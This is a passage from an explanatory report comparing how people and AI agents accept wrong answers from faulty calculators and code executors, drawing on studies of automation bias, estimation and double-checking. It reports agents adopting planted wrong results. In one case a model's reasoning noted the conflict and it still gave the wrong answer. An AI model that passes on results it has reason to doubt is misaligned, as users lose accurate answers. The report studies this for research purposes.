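Of the agents' operations, addition is closest to 1994 − 1942, because each number was equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the additions amounted to subtractions. Agents accepted 20.5% of the smaller errors in additions when the sign was right. The published rate for division, 36.6%, combines results with right and reversed signs. Even if every division result that agents accepted had the right sign, they would have accepted at most about 76% of the right-sign results, compared with the 93% of students who did not question 648. The published figures imply that agents accepted about 21% of products with a reversed sign.

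The agents accepted wrong results less often than people in all three matched comparisons, but this may not mean that they are better at rejecting a faulty calculator's results.

### Do agents really do better?

The student figures are roughly a minimum for acceptance, because some students counted as suspicious may still have entered the wrong answer. Correcting for this would widen the gap.

However, the two studies count differently, in a way that makes the agents look better. LaCour and colleagues left out students who did not type the full problem into the calculator, while Yang and colleagues counted every run of the code-executor test, including any in which the agent never successfully ran a program. If we count all the students too, the share who used the calculator and showed no suspicion falls from 79% to 62% for the subtraction, from 93% to 84% for the division, and from 42% to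 25% for −9 × −7. The last figure is close to the agents' 21%. So the agents' advantage on reversed signs may be very small, while their advantage on ordinary errors looks more robust.

Nobody measured how many of the students could have solved these problems without a calculator, so we can't compute their override rate. We can, however, work out how low it could have been. Suppose that a share *s* of the calculator users could do the subtraction alone, and that everyone who showed no suspicion accepted the result. At most 21.3% of users resisted the fault. Even if all of them were people who could do the subtraction, the override rate must be at least

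(*s* − 0.213) / *s*.

This is 57% if half of the users could do the subtraction and 76% if nine in ten could. It exceeds the agents' 50.9% if *s* is above about 43%, which seems very likely for 1994 − 1942. For the division, *s* only has to be above about 15%, but far fewer students can divide 6,766 by 12 in their heads.

The errors also differed in size, especially the larger ones. The students' 15% error was slightly above the median of the agents' smaller errors, so those are reasonably comparable. But the students' 120% error multiplied the answer by 2.2, while a typical larger error in the agents' test multiplied or divided it by about 11. Only about 4% of the agents' larger errors were smaller than the students' 120% error. The agents' 24.5% rate is therefore mostly for results much more absurd than an age of 114.

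The students and the agents also had different reasons to trust the tool. The students had years of experience with calculators, and this one worked correctly on the first two problems, but they could choose whether to use it. The agents were instructed to use the executor, but they solved each problem in a separate run, so they had no record of correct results from it. It is hard to say which situation encouraged more trust.

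Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. For smaller errors with the right sign, Muse Glimmer 30B accepted 6.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 16.7%, while six of the 14 models accepted between 73% and 88%, similar to the students' 79% and 93%. The average of 56.3% so depends on which models Yang and colleagues chose to test, and adding a few more from one family could change it considerably.

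The student figures are not very stable either. In the study with a prize, the 42% for the reversed sign became 61%.

Using a different human study for comparison could reverse the ranking of agents and people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Members of the general public switched to incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

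*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similarly low figure among medical experts, who estimated, before seeing an AI system's advice, whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. When experts changed their answer to agree with the AI system, the change was wrong in 38 of 67 cases.

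These percentages are far below the agents' override rate of 33.5% for smaller arithmetic errors. But the participants had already given their own answers, which may have made them harder to sway, and their tasks had little in common with arithmetic. The ranking of people and agents evidently depends on both the procedure and who is using the tool.

### Size, sign and ability

Since the levels are so hard to compare, it helps to ask whether the same things make people and agents more careful.

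Neither group reacts strongly to the size of an error when a problem gives only numbers. Agents accepted the larger errors only 11 percentage points less often, even though those errors were absurd. Stories may help both groups notice errors, since the larger error made students more suspicious mainly in the grandmother problem, and agents accepted fewer errors in word problems.

The sign of a result affects agents much more than it affects students. Agents accepted smaller errors almost four times as often when the sign was right as when it was wrong. Students were no more suspicious of answers that broke a rule, such as −63, than of answers that were merely too large. But the studies included only one product of two negative numbers, so students may have been unsure of that rule.

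Another quick check is to look at the last digit, which most of the students failed to do when they saw 60 instead of 52. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested whether models use this check by giving nine of them arithmetic problems with proposed answers. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, so a wrong answer of 137 has the right last digit, but 138 does not.

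All nine models favoured wrong answers that kept the correct last digit, and did so more for products than for divisions, where the last digit is harder to work out. This does not prove that they were checking the digit, because even before seeing a proposed answer, they assigned higher probability to wrong answers with the right last digit than to other wrong answers. After allowing for this, Kawada and Kellis found the strongest evidence of a separate check in only three models, two from the Gemma family and one from Qwen.

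Ability is less consistently linked to suspicion of wrong results in agents than in students. More numerate students were more suspicious in all three studies. Across Yang and colleagues' 14 models, the correlation between accuracy without the tool and acceptance of smaller errors is about −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. This may be partly because the students' numeracy test included estimation, which helps in spotting wrong results, while the models were tested only on exact calculation.

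Problem difficulty affects both groups, however. Students were less suspicious of the division than of the subtraction, and agents accepted more errors in logarithms than in additions. Kawada and Kellis also found that a slightly wrong answer can help a model on a hard problem and hurt it on an easy one. On problems a model almost never solved alone, seeing such an answer raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it gave the model a useful starting point. On problems a model would otherwise always have solved, it cut the success rate to 40.8%. So if people and agents differ in ability, giving them the same problems does not test them under equivalent conditions.

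### Failing to notice and failing to act

A user can accept a wrong result without noticing anything odd, or notice a conflict and accept the result anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that people follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system is better than their own judgement.

Suppose that a user notices a share *n* of the faults and accepts a share *k* of those it notices. If it accepts every fault it does not notice, its acceptance rate is

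(1 − *n*) + *nk*.

A user who accepts 60% of wrong results may notice only 40% of the faults and reject all of those, or may notice every fault and still accept 60% of the results. Looking more carefully would help in the first case, but a user who already notices every fault needs a better way to decide which answer to trust.

The students with the rigged calculator seem more like the first user. Assuming that only the students who retyped or corrected the subtraction noticed anything, *n* was 0.21 when the calculator showed 60. Others are more like the second user, such as the good estimators in the 1980 experiment, who usually blamed themselves for the conflict.

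At least one agent also resembles the second user. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering accepted the smaller error in 355 of Yang and colleagues' 900 runs, and its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those 355. If it also noticed the fault in all the other runs, then *n* was about 0.95 and *k* about 0.36. Both values are rough because the count of conflicts is probably too high.

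Part of this contrast between students and agents could come from how researchers observed them. They counted a passing doubt in Qwen's written reasoning as noticing the error, but they had no record of doubts that students kept to themselves.

Kawada and Kellis tested separately whether models can judge an answer and whether they use that ability. One test used logic puzzles whose solution is a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list. The researchers gave 12 models proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. When their task was to solve the puzzle, the models adopted these solutions in 93% to 100% of trials.

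When the models only had to judge the same faulty solutions, and had room to show their working, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3 32B rejected every faulty solution but adopted them all when solving the puzzles. A model that rejected everything would also do well on this measure, so Kawada and Kellis separately tested whether the models could judge individual conditions. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on a measure that gives equal weight to valid and invalid cases, where guessing would score 50%.

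The models judged the solutions in separate trials and may never have checked them while solving the puzzles, so this gap doesn't show that they ignored errors they had noticed. In similar tests with problems from physics and molecular biology, ten of the 12 models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of working, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, and on circuit and gene-sequence problems it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was short and 21% when it was long.

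For most of these models, the most likely failure is that they didn't notice the error because they didn't check the answer, though they could have. The same is probably true of many students who accepted 60. Qwen's behaviour in the code-executor test is different, because its reasoning already contained the conflict when it gave the wrong answer.

### Do models defer to machines as people do?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might have picked up people's attitudes to machines, which vary with the machine. The students in LaCour and colleagues' study rarely questioned a calculator, but people often avoid relying on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms a human forecaster. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion". Trusting the calculator more is not necessarily inconsistent, since a sum has only one correct answer but even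 a good forecast is sometimes wrong.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted two earlier experiments on algorithm aversion. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. People in the original survey had given broadly similar answers.

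The models stated a human-like distrust of algorithms, but favoured algorithms when they had to bet. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the better one would have bet on the algorithm half the time. For predictions of student performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time.

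Newer models have largely lost this inconsistency. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average trust ratings for the human and the algorithm were nearly equal. All six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The newer models also bet on the better predictor much more often. The researchers' statistical model estimated the chance of a correct bet for a smaller language model facing a typical task. When the human was the better predictor, that chance rose from about 31% in 2024 to about 93% in 2026. When the algorithm was better, it rose from about 78% to about 98%. The remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

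These experiments are only indirect evidence about faulty tools, because the models saw each predictor's record and chose between two outside sources, while an agent with a code executor chooses between the tool's answer and its own. Kawada and Kellis tested something closer to that situation by varying the source of a wrong answer while keeping the number the same.

In arithmetic, all nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from a tool than when it came from a user. Every model was also more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer if the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found that agents accepted far more wrong numbers from an executor than from a user, but their two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool. Here, mentioning a calculator in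 the user's message was enough to raise the adoption rate.

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a proposed answer with an equation. Let the odds be the probability a model gives to the proposed wrong answer divided by the probability it gives to the correct one. Then

log(odds after the message) = *w* × log(odds before the message) + effect of the message.

Someone who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability would give their earlier judgement its full weight (*w* = 1). In the nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. For example, if a model initially considers the correct answer 20 times as likely as the wrong one and *w* is 0.4, that ratio falls to about 3.3 before the message's own effect is included.

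In every model, *w* was lower for tools than for users. A tool's result therefore seems both to make the proposed number more attractive and to weaken the model's commitment to its own answer. This resembles a person who trusts a calculator more than their own arithmetic.

But the preference for tools reversed in two Llama models when Kawada and Kellis added word problems, linear equations and logic puzzles to the analysis. LaCour and colleagues did not test whether students would have accepted 60 as readily from a classmate, so we don't know how much of their trust was specific to calculators. Models can give a machine's answer extra weight in arithmetic, but whether they do so as much as people is unknown.

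### A matched experiment

A fairer experiment would give people and agents the same problems, the same wrong answers and the same experience with the tool. It should include at least two human groups, such as undergraduates and people who calculate at work, and report each model's results separately.

Researchers would first measure how well people and agents do without the tool. Each person could solve three problems of the same type as the one in the main test but with different numbers, such as 1987 − 1935, and would count as able to solve that type if they got at least two right. The numbers should differ because someone who has already worked out that 1994 − 1942 is 52 is likely to remember it when the calculator shows 60. Agents could take the same test in separate runs, which would make the two override rates comparable.

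These unaided answers would also show which mistakes each group tends to make, which matters when choosing the faults to plant. Kawada and Kellis found that models are especially likely to accept a wrong answer that they might have produced themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for similar wrong answers. If the planted faults resembled one group's usual mistakes, that group would look more gullible. The main comparison should therefore use faults that are rare mistakes in both groups, and a separate test should cover common mistakes.

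Next, both people and agents would use the tool on a series of problems. The tool might work on the first 20 and then fail on one in ten. The agent's earlier calls would stay in view so that it has the same record of the tool's performance as a person. Both groups would receive the same instructions, which should allow them to use the tool without telling them to. The faults should include errors of 15% and 120% and reversed signs, in both bare sums and word problems. Some faults should disappear when the user repeats the calculation and others should persist, because repeating it is a sensible response only to the first kind.

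Everyone would also have the same optional box for comments on each answer. The researchers would then score four things separately:

| Measure | After a wrong result | After a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the tool's | Acceptance | Correct reliance |
| User repeats or varies the calculation | Re-checking | False alarm |
| User gives a different answer | Rejection, whether or not the new answer is right | False alarm |
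| User expresses doubt in the comment box | Warning | False alarm |

How often each group rejects correct results (the right-hand column) can change which group does better. If people reject 60% of wrong results and 20% of correct ones, while agents reject 50% and 1%, the agents accept more wrong results but are much better at telling them from correct ones.

Some of the people could think aloud while they work, so that researchers can compare their remarks with the agents' written reasoning and distinguish failing to notice a wrong result from noticing it but not acting. The rest should work silently, since having to explain each step might make people more careful.

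The analysis should compare people and agents on the same problems, and also on problems matched so that each group finds its own equally hard. The second comparison would remove the advantage of a group that rejects more wrong results only because it is better at arithmetic. Most current models would easily solve 1994 − 1942, so the problem set needs some calculations that models often get wrong without a tool.

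If each person faced one faulty result, the human part of the study would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 40%. Running one model 390 times would measure that model's acceptance rate about as precisely, but the researchers would need to test many different models to learn about agents in general.

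## Which habits help people catch a wrong result?

People catch more wrong results if they have seen the tool fail, or if they have to think about the problem before seeing the tool's answer. Among people who had seen an automated aid fail in one experiment, 4.5% followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Rough estimates can also expose many wrong results within seconds, including the rigged calculator's 60 and 648. But people seldom estimate unless prompted, and even adults sometimes get their estimates badly wrong.

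### Five ways to estimate

An estimation check compares a result with a rough value or range that the user has worked out separately. Craghead describes five strategies for doing this, which come from the mathematics educator Barbara Reys:

| Strategy | Problem | Estimate | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digits | 436 + 719 + 284 + 562 | 1,800 + 200 = 2,000 | 2,001 |
| Clustering | 4,823 + 5,371 + 5,089 + 4,694 + 5,142 | 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 | 25,119 |
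| Compatible numbers | 3,388 ÷ 7 | 3,500 ÷ 7 = 500 | 484 |
| Rounding to a range | 465 × 87 | 400 × 80 = 32,000 to 500 × 90 = 45,000 | 40,455 |
| Special values | 0.48 × 36 | ½ × 36 = 18 | 17.28 |

A person can estimate a sum from its leading digits by adding the hundreds first (4 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 18, so 1,800) and then adjusting for the rest. Here 36 and 62 make about 100, as do 19 and 84, so the estimate rises to 2,000. Clustering works when all the numbers are close to a common value. Compatible numbers are easy to combine, so 3,388 becomes 3,500 because 7 goes into 35. Rounding both numbers down gives the lower limit of a range, and rounding both up gives the upper limit. Special values are simple numbers close to awkward ones, such as a half for 0.48.

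Rounding can be less accurate for products than for sums. In one example from *Analysis of Strategies of Mathematical Estimation Among Secondary Students*, by Cortés Flores, Backhoff Escudero and Organista Sandoval, clustering turns a sum of 539,629 into 540,000, an error of less than 0.1%. In another, rounding 47 × 66 to 50 × 70 gives 3,500, which is 13% above the exact answer of 3,102 because both changes increase the product.

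Rounding one number up and the other down avoids much of this error. *Taking the Guesswork out of Computational Estimation* (Cochran and Dugger, 2013) describes a seventh-grade pupil who estimated the cost of 37 party platters at $11.56 each by multiplying 40 by $11. The pupil got $440, only 3% above the exact $427.72. Rounding both numbers up would have given $480.

Another solution is to adjust the estimate at the end. Levin (1981), in *Estimation techniques for arithmetic*, rounds 589 × 49.3 to 600 × 50 = 30,000, then lowers the estimate to 29,000 because rounding raised both numbers. The exact answer is about 29,038.

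### Checks on digits, signs, units and size

Some checks can reject an answer without estimating the correct one. For example, 1994 − 1942 must end in 2, so 60 is wrong. Checking only whether the answer is odd or even would not catch this error, because 60 and the correct answer, 52, are both even, although LaCour and colleagues describe 60 as ending in 0 "rather than an even number".

Checking the last digit would catch nine in ten wrong whole-number answers if their last digits were random. It misses answers that are off by a multiple of ten, such as 62 or 152 instead of 52, and is little help with divisions whose result isn't a whole number.

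For 6,766 ÷ 12, finding a limit that the answer can't exceed is better than making a rough estimate, because a correctly calculated limit never rules out a right answer. The limit here is 600, since 12 × 600 is 7,200, so a result of 648 must be wrong.

People can reject −63 as the product of two negative numbers by checking the sign. Checking units is more useful for catching the user's own mistakes. For example, a student who divides a $6,766 tuition bill by four classes gets $1,691.50 per class, but the question asked for the price per credit hour.

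To check the size of 0.0034 × 64,534, Levin writes each number as a fraction between 0.1 and 1 times a power of ten:

0.34 × 10⁻² and 0.64534 × 10⁵.

The powers of ten multiply to 10³ and the two fractions multiply to less than 1, so the answer must be below 1,000. If a calculator shows 2,194.156, the user entered the wrong numbers. The correct answer is 219.4156, so the user probably misplaced a decimal point.

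This check is much weaker at catching answers that are too small. Two fractions of at least 0.1 have a product of at least 0.01, so the method only shows that the answer is between 10 and 1,000. If the user had misplaced the decimal point the other way and got 21.94156, the check would have missed the error.

When exact accuracy matters, Levin suggests repeating the calculation, sometimes in reverse. A student who got 648 for 6,766 ÷ 12 could enter 648 × 12, which would give 6,766 if 648 were correct. The rigged calculator would have added 15% to this product too and shown about 8,942, exposing the fault.

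But working backwards on the same machine can also make a wrong answer look right. For −9 × −7, the rigged calculator reversed the sign of every answer, so it showed −63. A student who checked this by entering −63 ÷ −7 would have seen −9, the number the problem started with. Checking mentally or on another device would have avoided this problem.

### How close does an estimate have to be?

Suppose that an estimate *E* is always within a fraction *t* of the correct answer *T*, which is positive. Then *E* is between (1 − *t*)*T* and (1 + *t*)*T*. The user doesn't know *T* but can work out that it must be between

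*E* / (1 + *t*) and *E* / (1 − *t*).

The user rejects any result outside this range. Now suppose that a fault multiplies the correct answer by *r*, so the tool shows *rT*. If *r* is above 1, the fault is hardest to catch when the estimate is as high as possible, *E* = (1 + *t*)*T*. The top of the range is then (1 + *t*)*T* / (1 − *t*), so the user is certain to catch the fault if

*r* > (1 + *t*) / (1 − *t*).

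If a fault makes the answer too small, the user is certain to catch it when *r* is below (1 − *t*) / (1 + *t*).

| Estimate always within | Certain to catch results too high by more than | Certain to catch results too low by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |

An estimate within 5% of the correct answer is therefore certain to expose a 15% error like the one in the first rigged-calculator study, but an estimate within 10% may not. If the second estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in its 10% range, it catches the error about two-thirds of the time. To be certain of catching a fault that multiplies the correct answer by *r*, the user needs an estimate within (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1) of the correct answer. This is about 7% for the 15% error and 37.5% for the 120% error, so even a crude estimate should have exposed an age of 114.

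A range found by rounding is often lopsided. The exact value of 465 × 87 is 40,455, so a result falls outside the range from 32,000 to 45,000 only if it is more than 11% too high or more than 21% too low. This check would catch a calculator that added 15% but miss one that took off 15%.

Estimates of this kind are unlikely to catch an error of a few percent. One of Cortés Flores and colleagues' own examples contains such an error. They estimate 23/45 × 720 as half of 720, or 360, and then also list 360 as the exact result, although the exact answer is 368.

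### How good are people's estimates?

The formula assumes that the estimate is always within the stated margin, but people's estimates are sometimes off by a factor of ten. *Solving Math Problems Approximately* (Ganor-Stern, 2016) gives the example of estimating 85 × 43 as 320, when the exact answer is 3,655. In an earlier study of two-digit multiplication by Ganor-Stern and Siegler, 9% of adults' estimates, 28% of eighth graders' and 52% of sixth graders' had errors like this. Most of these estimates were ten times too small, so a correct calculator result would have looked ten times too large.

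Good estimators have some reason to blame themselves when they disagree with a calculator. Suppose that 2.5% of calculator results are wrong for any reason, including typing mistakes, and that an estimate disagrees with all of the wrong results and 9% of the correct ones. When the two disagree, the calculator's result is wrong only about 22% of the time. But if the user estimates again by a different method, with independent errors, and the second estimate also disagrees with the result, the result is wrong about 76% of the time. A second estimate is therefore a much better response to a disagreement than immediately trusting either number.

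People might do better if they only had to judge whether a result was too large or too small. Ganor-Stern tested this by showing 28 adults multiplication problems with two two-digit numbers, each with another number below it, and asking whether the exact answer was larger or smaller than that number. They took 3.7 seconds on average, and were wrong 18% of the time when the number shown was about half or twice the exact answer and 14% when it was about a fifth or five times the answer.

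The children did about as well as the adults on the easier comparisons, so some of the mistakes there may have been lapses, such as pressing the wrong key. Across all ages, people were wrong more often when the number shown was too large (21%) than when it was too small (15%). Results that are too large, as most of the rigged calculator's were, may therefore be harder to recognise than results that are too small.

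Even people who estimate well can have trouble judging someone else's answer. Cortés Flores and colleagues interviewed the 12 best estimators among 248 secondary students in Ensenada, Mexico. All 12 gave acceptable estimates for problems such as 474,257 ÷ 8,127. But only a quarter correctly picked the reasonable answer from several options for sums of fractions, the skill they would need to catch a wrong result. The fractions may have been part of the difficulty, since the students also did worse when estimating 12/13 + 7/8 themselves.

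People who estimate can also accept a poor estimate. One of Cochran and Dugger's pupils, asked how many rows of six would hold 374 theatre seats, divided 370 by 10 and said that the answer was reasonable. That gives 37 rows instead of about 62.

Many people don't estimate even when a problem invites it. Cochran and Dugger asked 26 pupils in sixth to eighth grade "about" how much something cost or how many there were. Exact calculation was the second most common method, after rounding. One pupil worked out half of $325.72 to the cent and explained, "I am always exact out of habit."

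### Does teaching estimation help?

Craghead reports that students estimate significantly better when they are taught strategies other than rounding, and that few discover these strategies themselves. In one study Craghead cites, about 70% of sixth and eighth graders used only rounding, even though the researchers allowed just a few seconds per problem to prevent exact calculation.

It is less clear whether better estimators catch more faults. A short search found no experiment that taught people to estimate and then tested whether they caught more of a faulty calculator's errors, though one may exist. A 1984 report by Reys, Trafton, Reys and Zawojewski may contain relevant evidence. Craghead cites it for the benefits of teaching estimation, and LaCour and colleagues cite it as an earlier use of a rigged calculator. Neither says whether the teaching changed how students responded to the calculator.

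The indirect evidence is mixed. The rigged-calculator studies found only a correlation between numeracy and suspicion, and the good estimators in the 1980 experiment usually deferred to the calculator. A course on catching faults would probably need to teach people both how to estimate and what to do when their estimate disagrees with the calculator.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

In a commit-first procedure, people record their own answer before they see the aid's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think as they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 adults recruited online.

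The participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options and then chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, with the option to revise afterward, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

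The table shows how participants did at picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps helped considerably when the AI was wrong. Participants followed its wrong suggestions less often, by 0.36 standard deviations, and answered correctly more often, by 0.66. But they still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

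The forcing steps did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. For those questions, the averages in the table imply that participants were correct about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step, so they probably rejected some good suggestions too. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the difference could be due to chance.

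Forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If that drop is real, the steps would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. They would be more useful where missing an error does more harm than needlessly rejecting a correct result, or where people have a more reliable way to check the suggestion. For example, someone who knows the answer must be below 600 can reject 648 without risk of rejecting a correct result.

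The experiment also doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting or clicking a button, because the results of the three steps did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they made their own choice before seeing an AI system's recommendation. The 30-second wait may have given people time to form a view, whereas a four-second wait made no detectable difference with the rigged calculator. But waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 questions would take 50 minutes, while estimating at the speed of Ganor-Stern's adults would take about six.

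When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worse with the designs they trusted more or wanted to use more. They also rated the AI system as more complex when it included a forcing step. Users may therefore turn such steps off if they have the choice.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps most helped people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, a forcing step raised these people's success at finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29%, and other people's from 9% to 26%. The difference was clearer for success at both finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought and from 3% to 6% among the others.

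### Seeing the aid fail

Warning people that an aid can be wrong is often not enough, but seeing it fail can make them more careful. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The experimenters told them the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

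For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Two of the 44 students (4.5%) who had seen the earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4%) who had not. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Because only 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, the size of the benefit from seeing an early failure is uncertain.

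Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail early looked at 97.4% of the information needed to check the diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, but did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the other group's level. This lower trust could be harmful if it led people to reject good advice.

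A failure seems to make people more careful only about the function that failed. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a similar simulation with 23 students. During training, about half of the students had an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults. The others only heard that the aid might fail.

When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 18% of the students who had seen missed alarms in training also overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. The second time, the rates were 18% and 22%, so most of the second group seem to have learned the same lesson from a single missed alarm. The students trained with missed alarms also looked up about a third more information while the system seemed to be working normally (19.1 items a minute compared with 14.4), so staying vigilant took some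 effort in this case.

But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) found the reverse: training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Training should therefore include each kind of failure that people need to catch, since a student who has seen a calculator give a wrong total may still trust its graphs.

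Feedback may also matter. In both simulations, people could learn that the aid had failed, either from the experimenter or because an alarm stayed on after a wrong repair. The students with the rigged calculator never learned during the study whether their doubts were right. This may be why they showed little consistent sign of becoming more suspicious of later answers after doubting one.

### Asking a second person

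Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. If each person catches 60% of errors, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

In practice, the gain is likely to be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each person catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each person still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. If the second person accepts the first person's verdict half of the time, the combined rate falls to about 68%.

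Nurses rarely make these checks independently. In one children's hospital, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* reports that hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only about 1% of the 3,563 received an independent one. Most nurses did the required checks, but usually one nurse in the pair shared information that could influence the other.

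*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) found that, compared with a check by one nurse, double checks of this kind made little difference to how often errors occurred or how serious they were. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, and the researchers estimated that double-checking used 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

Errors were less common and less serious when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. This may mean voluntary checks are more careful, but the nurses who did them may also have been more careful in general or had more time.

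*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. Ten of its 13 studies were observational, and most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. The summary of a later randomised trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), says that no empirical evidence had shown independent double checks to be better at detecting errors. Independence is a sensible goal, but requiring a second signature does not ensure that the second check is independent.

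### Comparing instruments and earlier results

A second instrument can check the first if the two don't share a fault. Suppose an aircraft has three airspeed indicators, each wrong on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. If two agree and the third differs, the third is the faulty one at least 99.9% of the time, because otherwise the other two must both have failed on the same flight and happened to show the same wrong speed.

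The calculation fails if the instruments share a source, as the captain's airspeed indicator and the overspeed warning did on Birgenair Flight 301. Comparing the first officer's indicator with the standby one would have been a better test. Pilots can't easily work out such connections in an emergency, so they need to know beforehand which readings are independent.

People who compare readings more thoroughly seem to catch more faults. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who rejected the final wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant information when checking earlier diagnoses, while those who accepted it had looked at 49%. This doesn't prove that the extra checking helped them catch the error, since they may also have understood the system better.

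People can look at the right readings and still accept a wrong result. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had looked at everything they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. Writing down what each reading should be before looking at it might help, because a mismatch would then be harder to overlook, but neither experiment tested this.

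If there is no second instrument, an earlier result can serve as a reference. Medical laboratories do this with "delta checks", which flag a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one. A large change may mean that someone mixed up two samples or that the patient's condition has changed.

False alarms can outnumber real faults in such a check. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is mixed up, and that the check flags 80% of mix-ups and also 5% of correct results, because the patient has changed. Only about 1.6% of the flagged results are then mix-ups. If the laboratory flags only larger changes, and so catches 50% of mix-ups but flags 0.5% of correct results, the figure rises to about 9%. Even then, a flag is a good reason to test a new sample but not to discard the result, which may be the first sign that the patient is getting worse.

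## Do the same habits work for agents?

Some do, but the gains are usually modest. Telling agents to verify conflicting results cut their acceptance of wrong arithmetic from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Checking a tool's claims in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the claims were misleading, but helped another model less. None of the five studies behind these findings tested one of the most widely recommended human habits, making a rough estimate before looking at the result.

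| Habit in people | Nearest version tested on agents |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the aid can fail | A warning in the prompt |
| Checking the sign, size and last digit | A checklist of the same points |
| Comparing a second instrument | An instruction to look for independent evidence |
| Answering before seeing the aid's answer | Auditing code before seeing a tool's notes |
| Asking a second person | A separate check of the tool's claims, or a monitoring model |
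| Having seen the aid fail | Training on examples with wrong results (a loose match) |
| Estimating the answer first | None in these studies |

### Warnings and checklists

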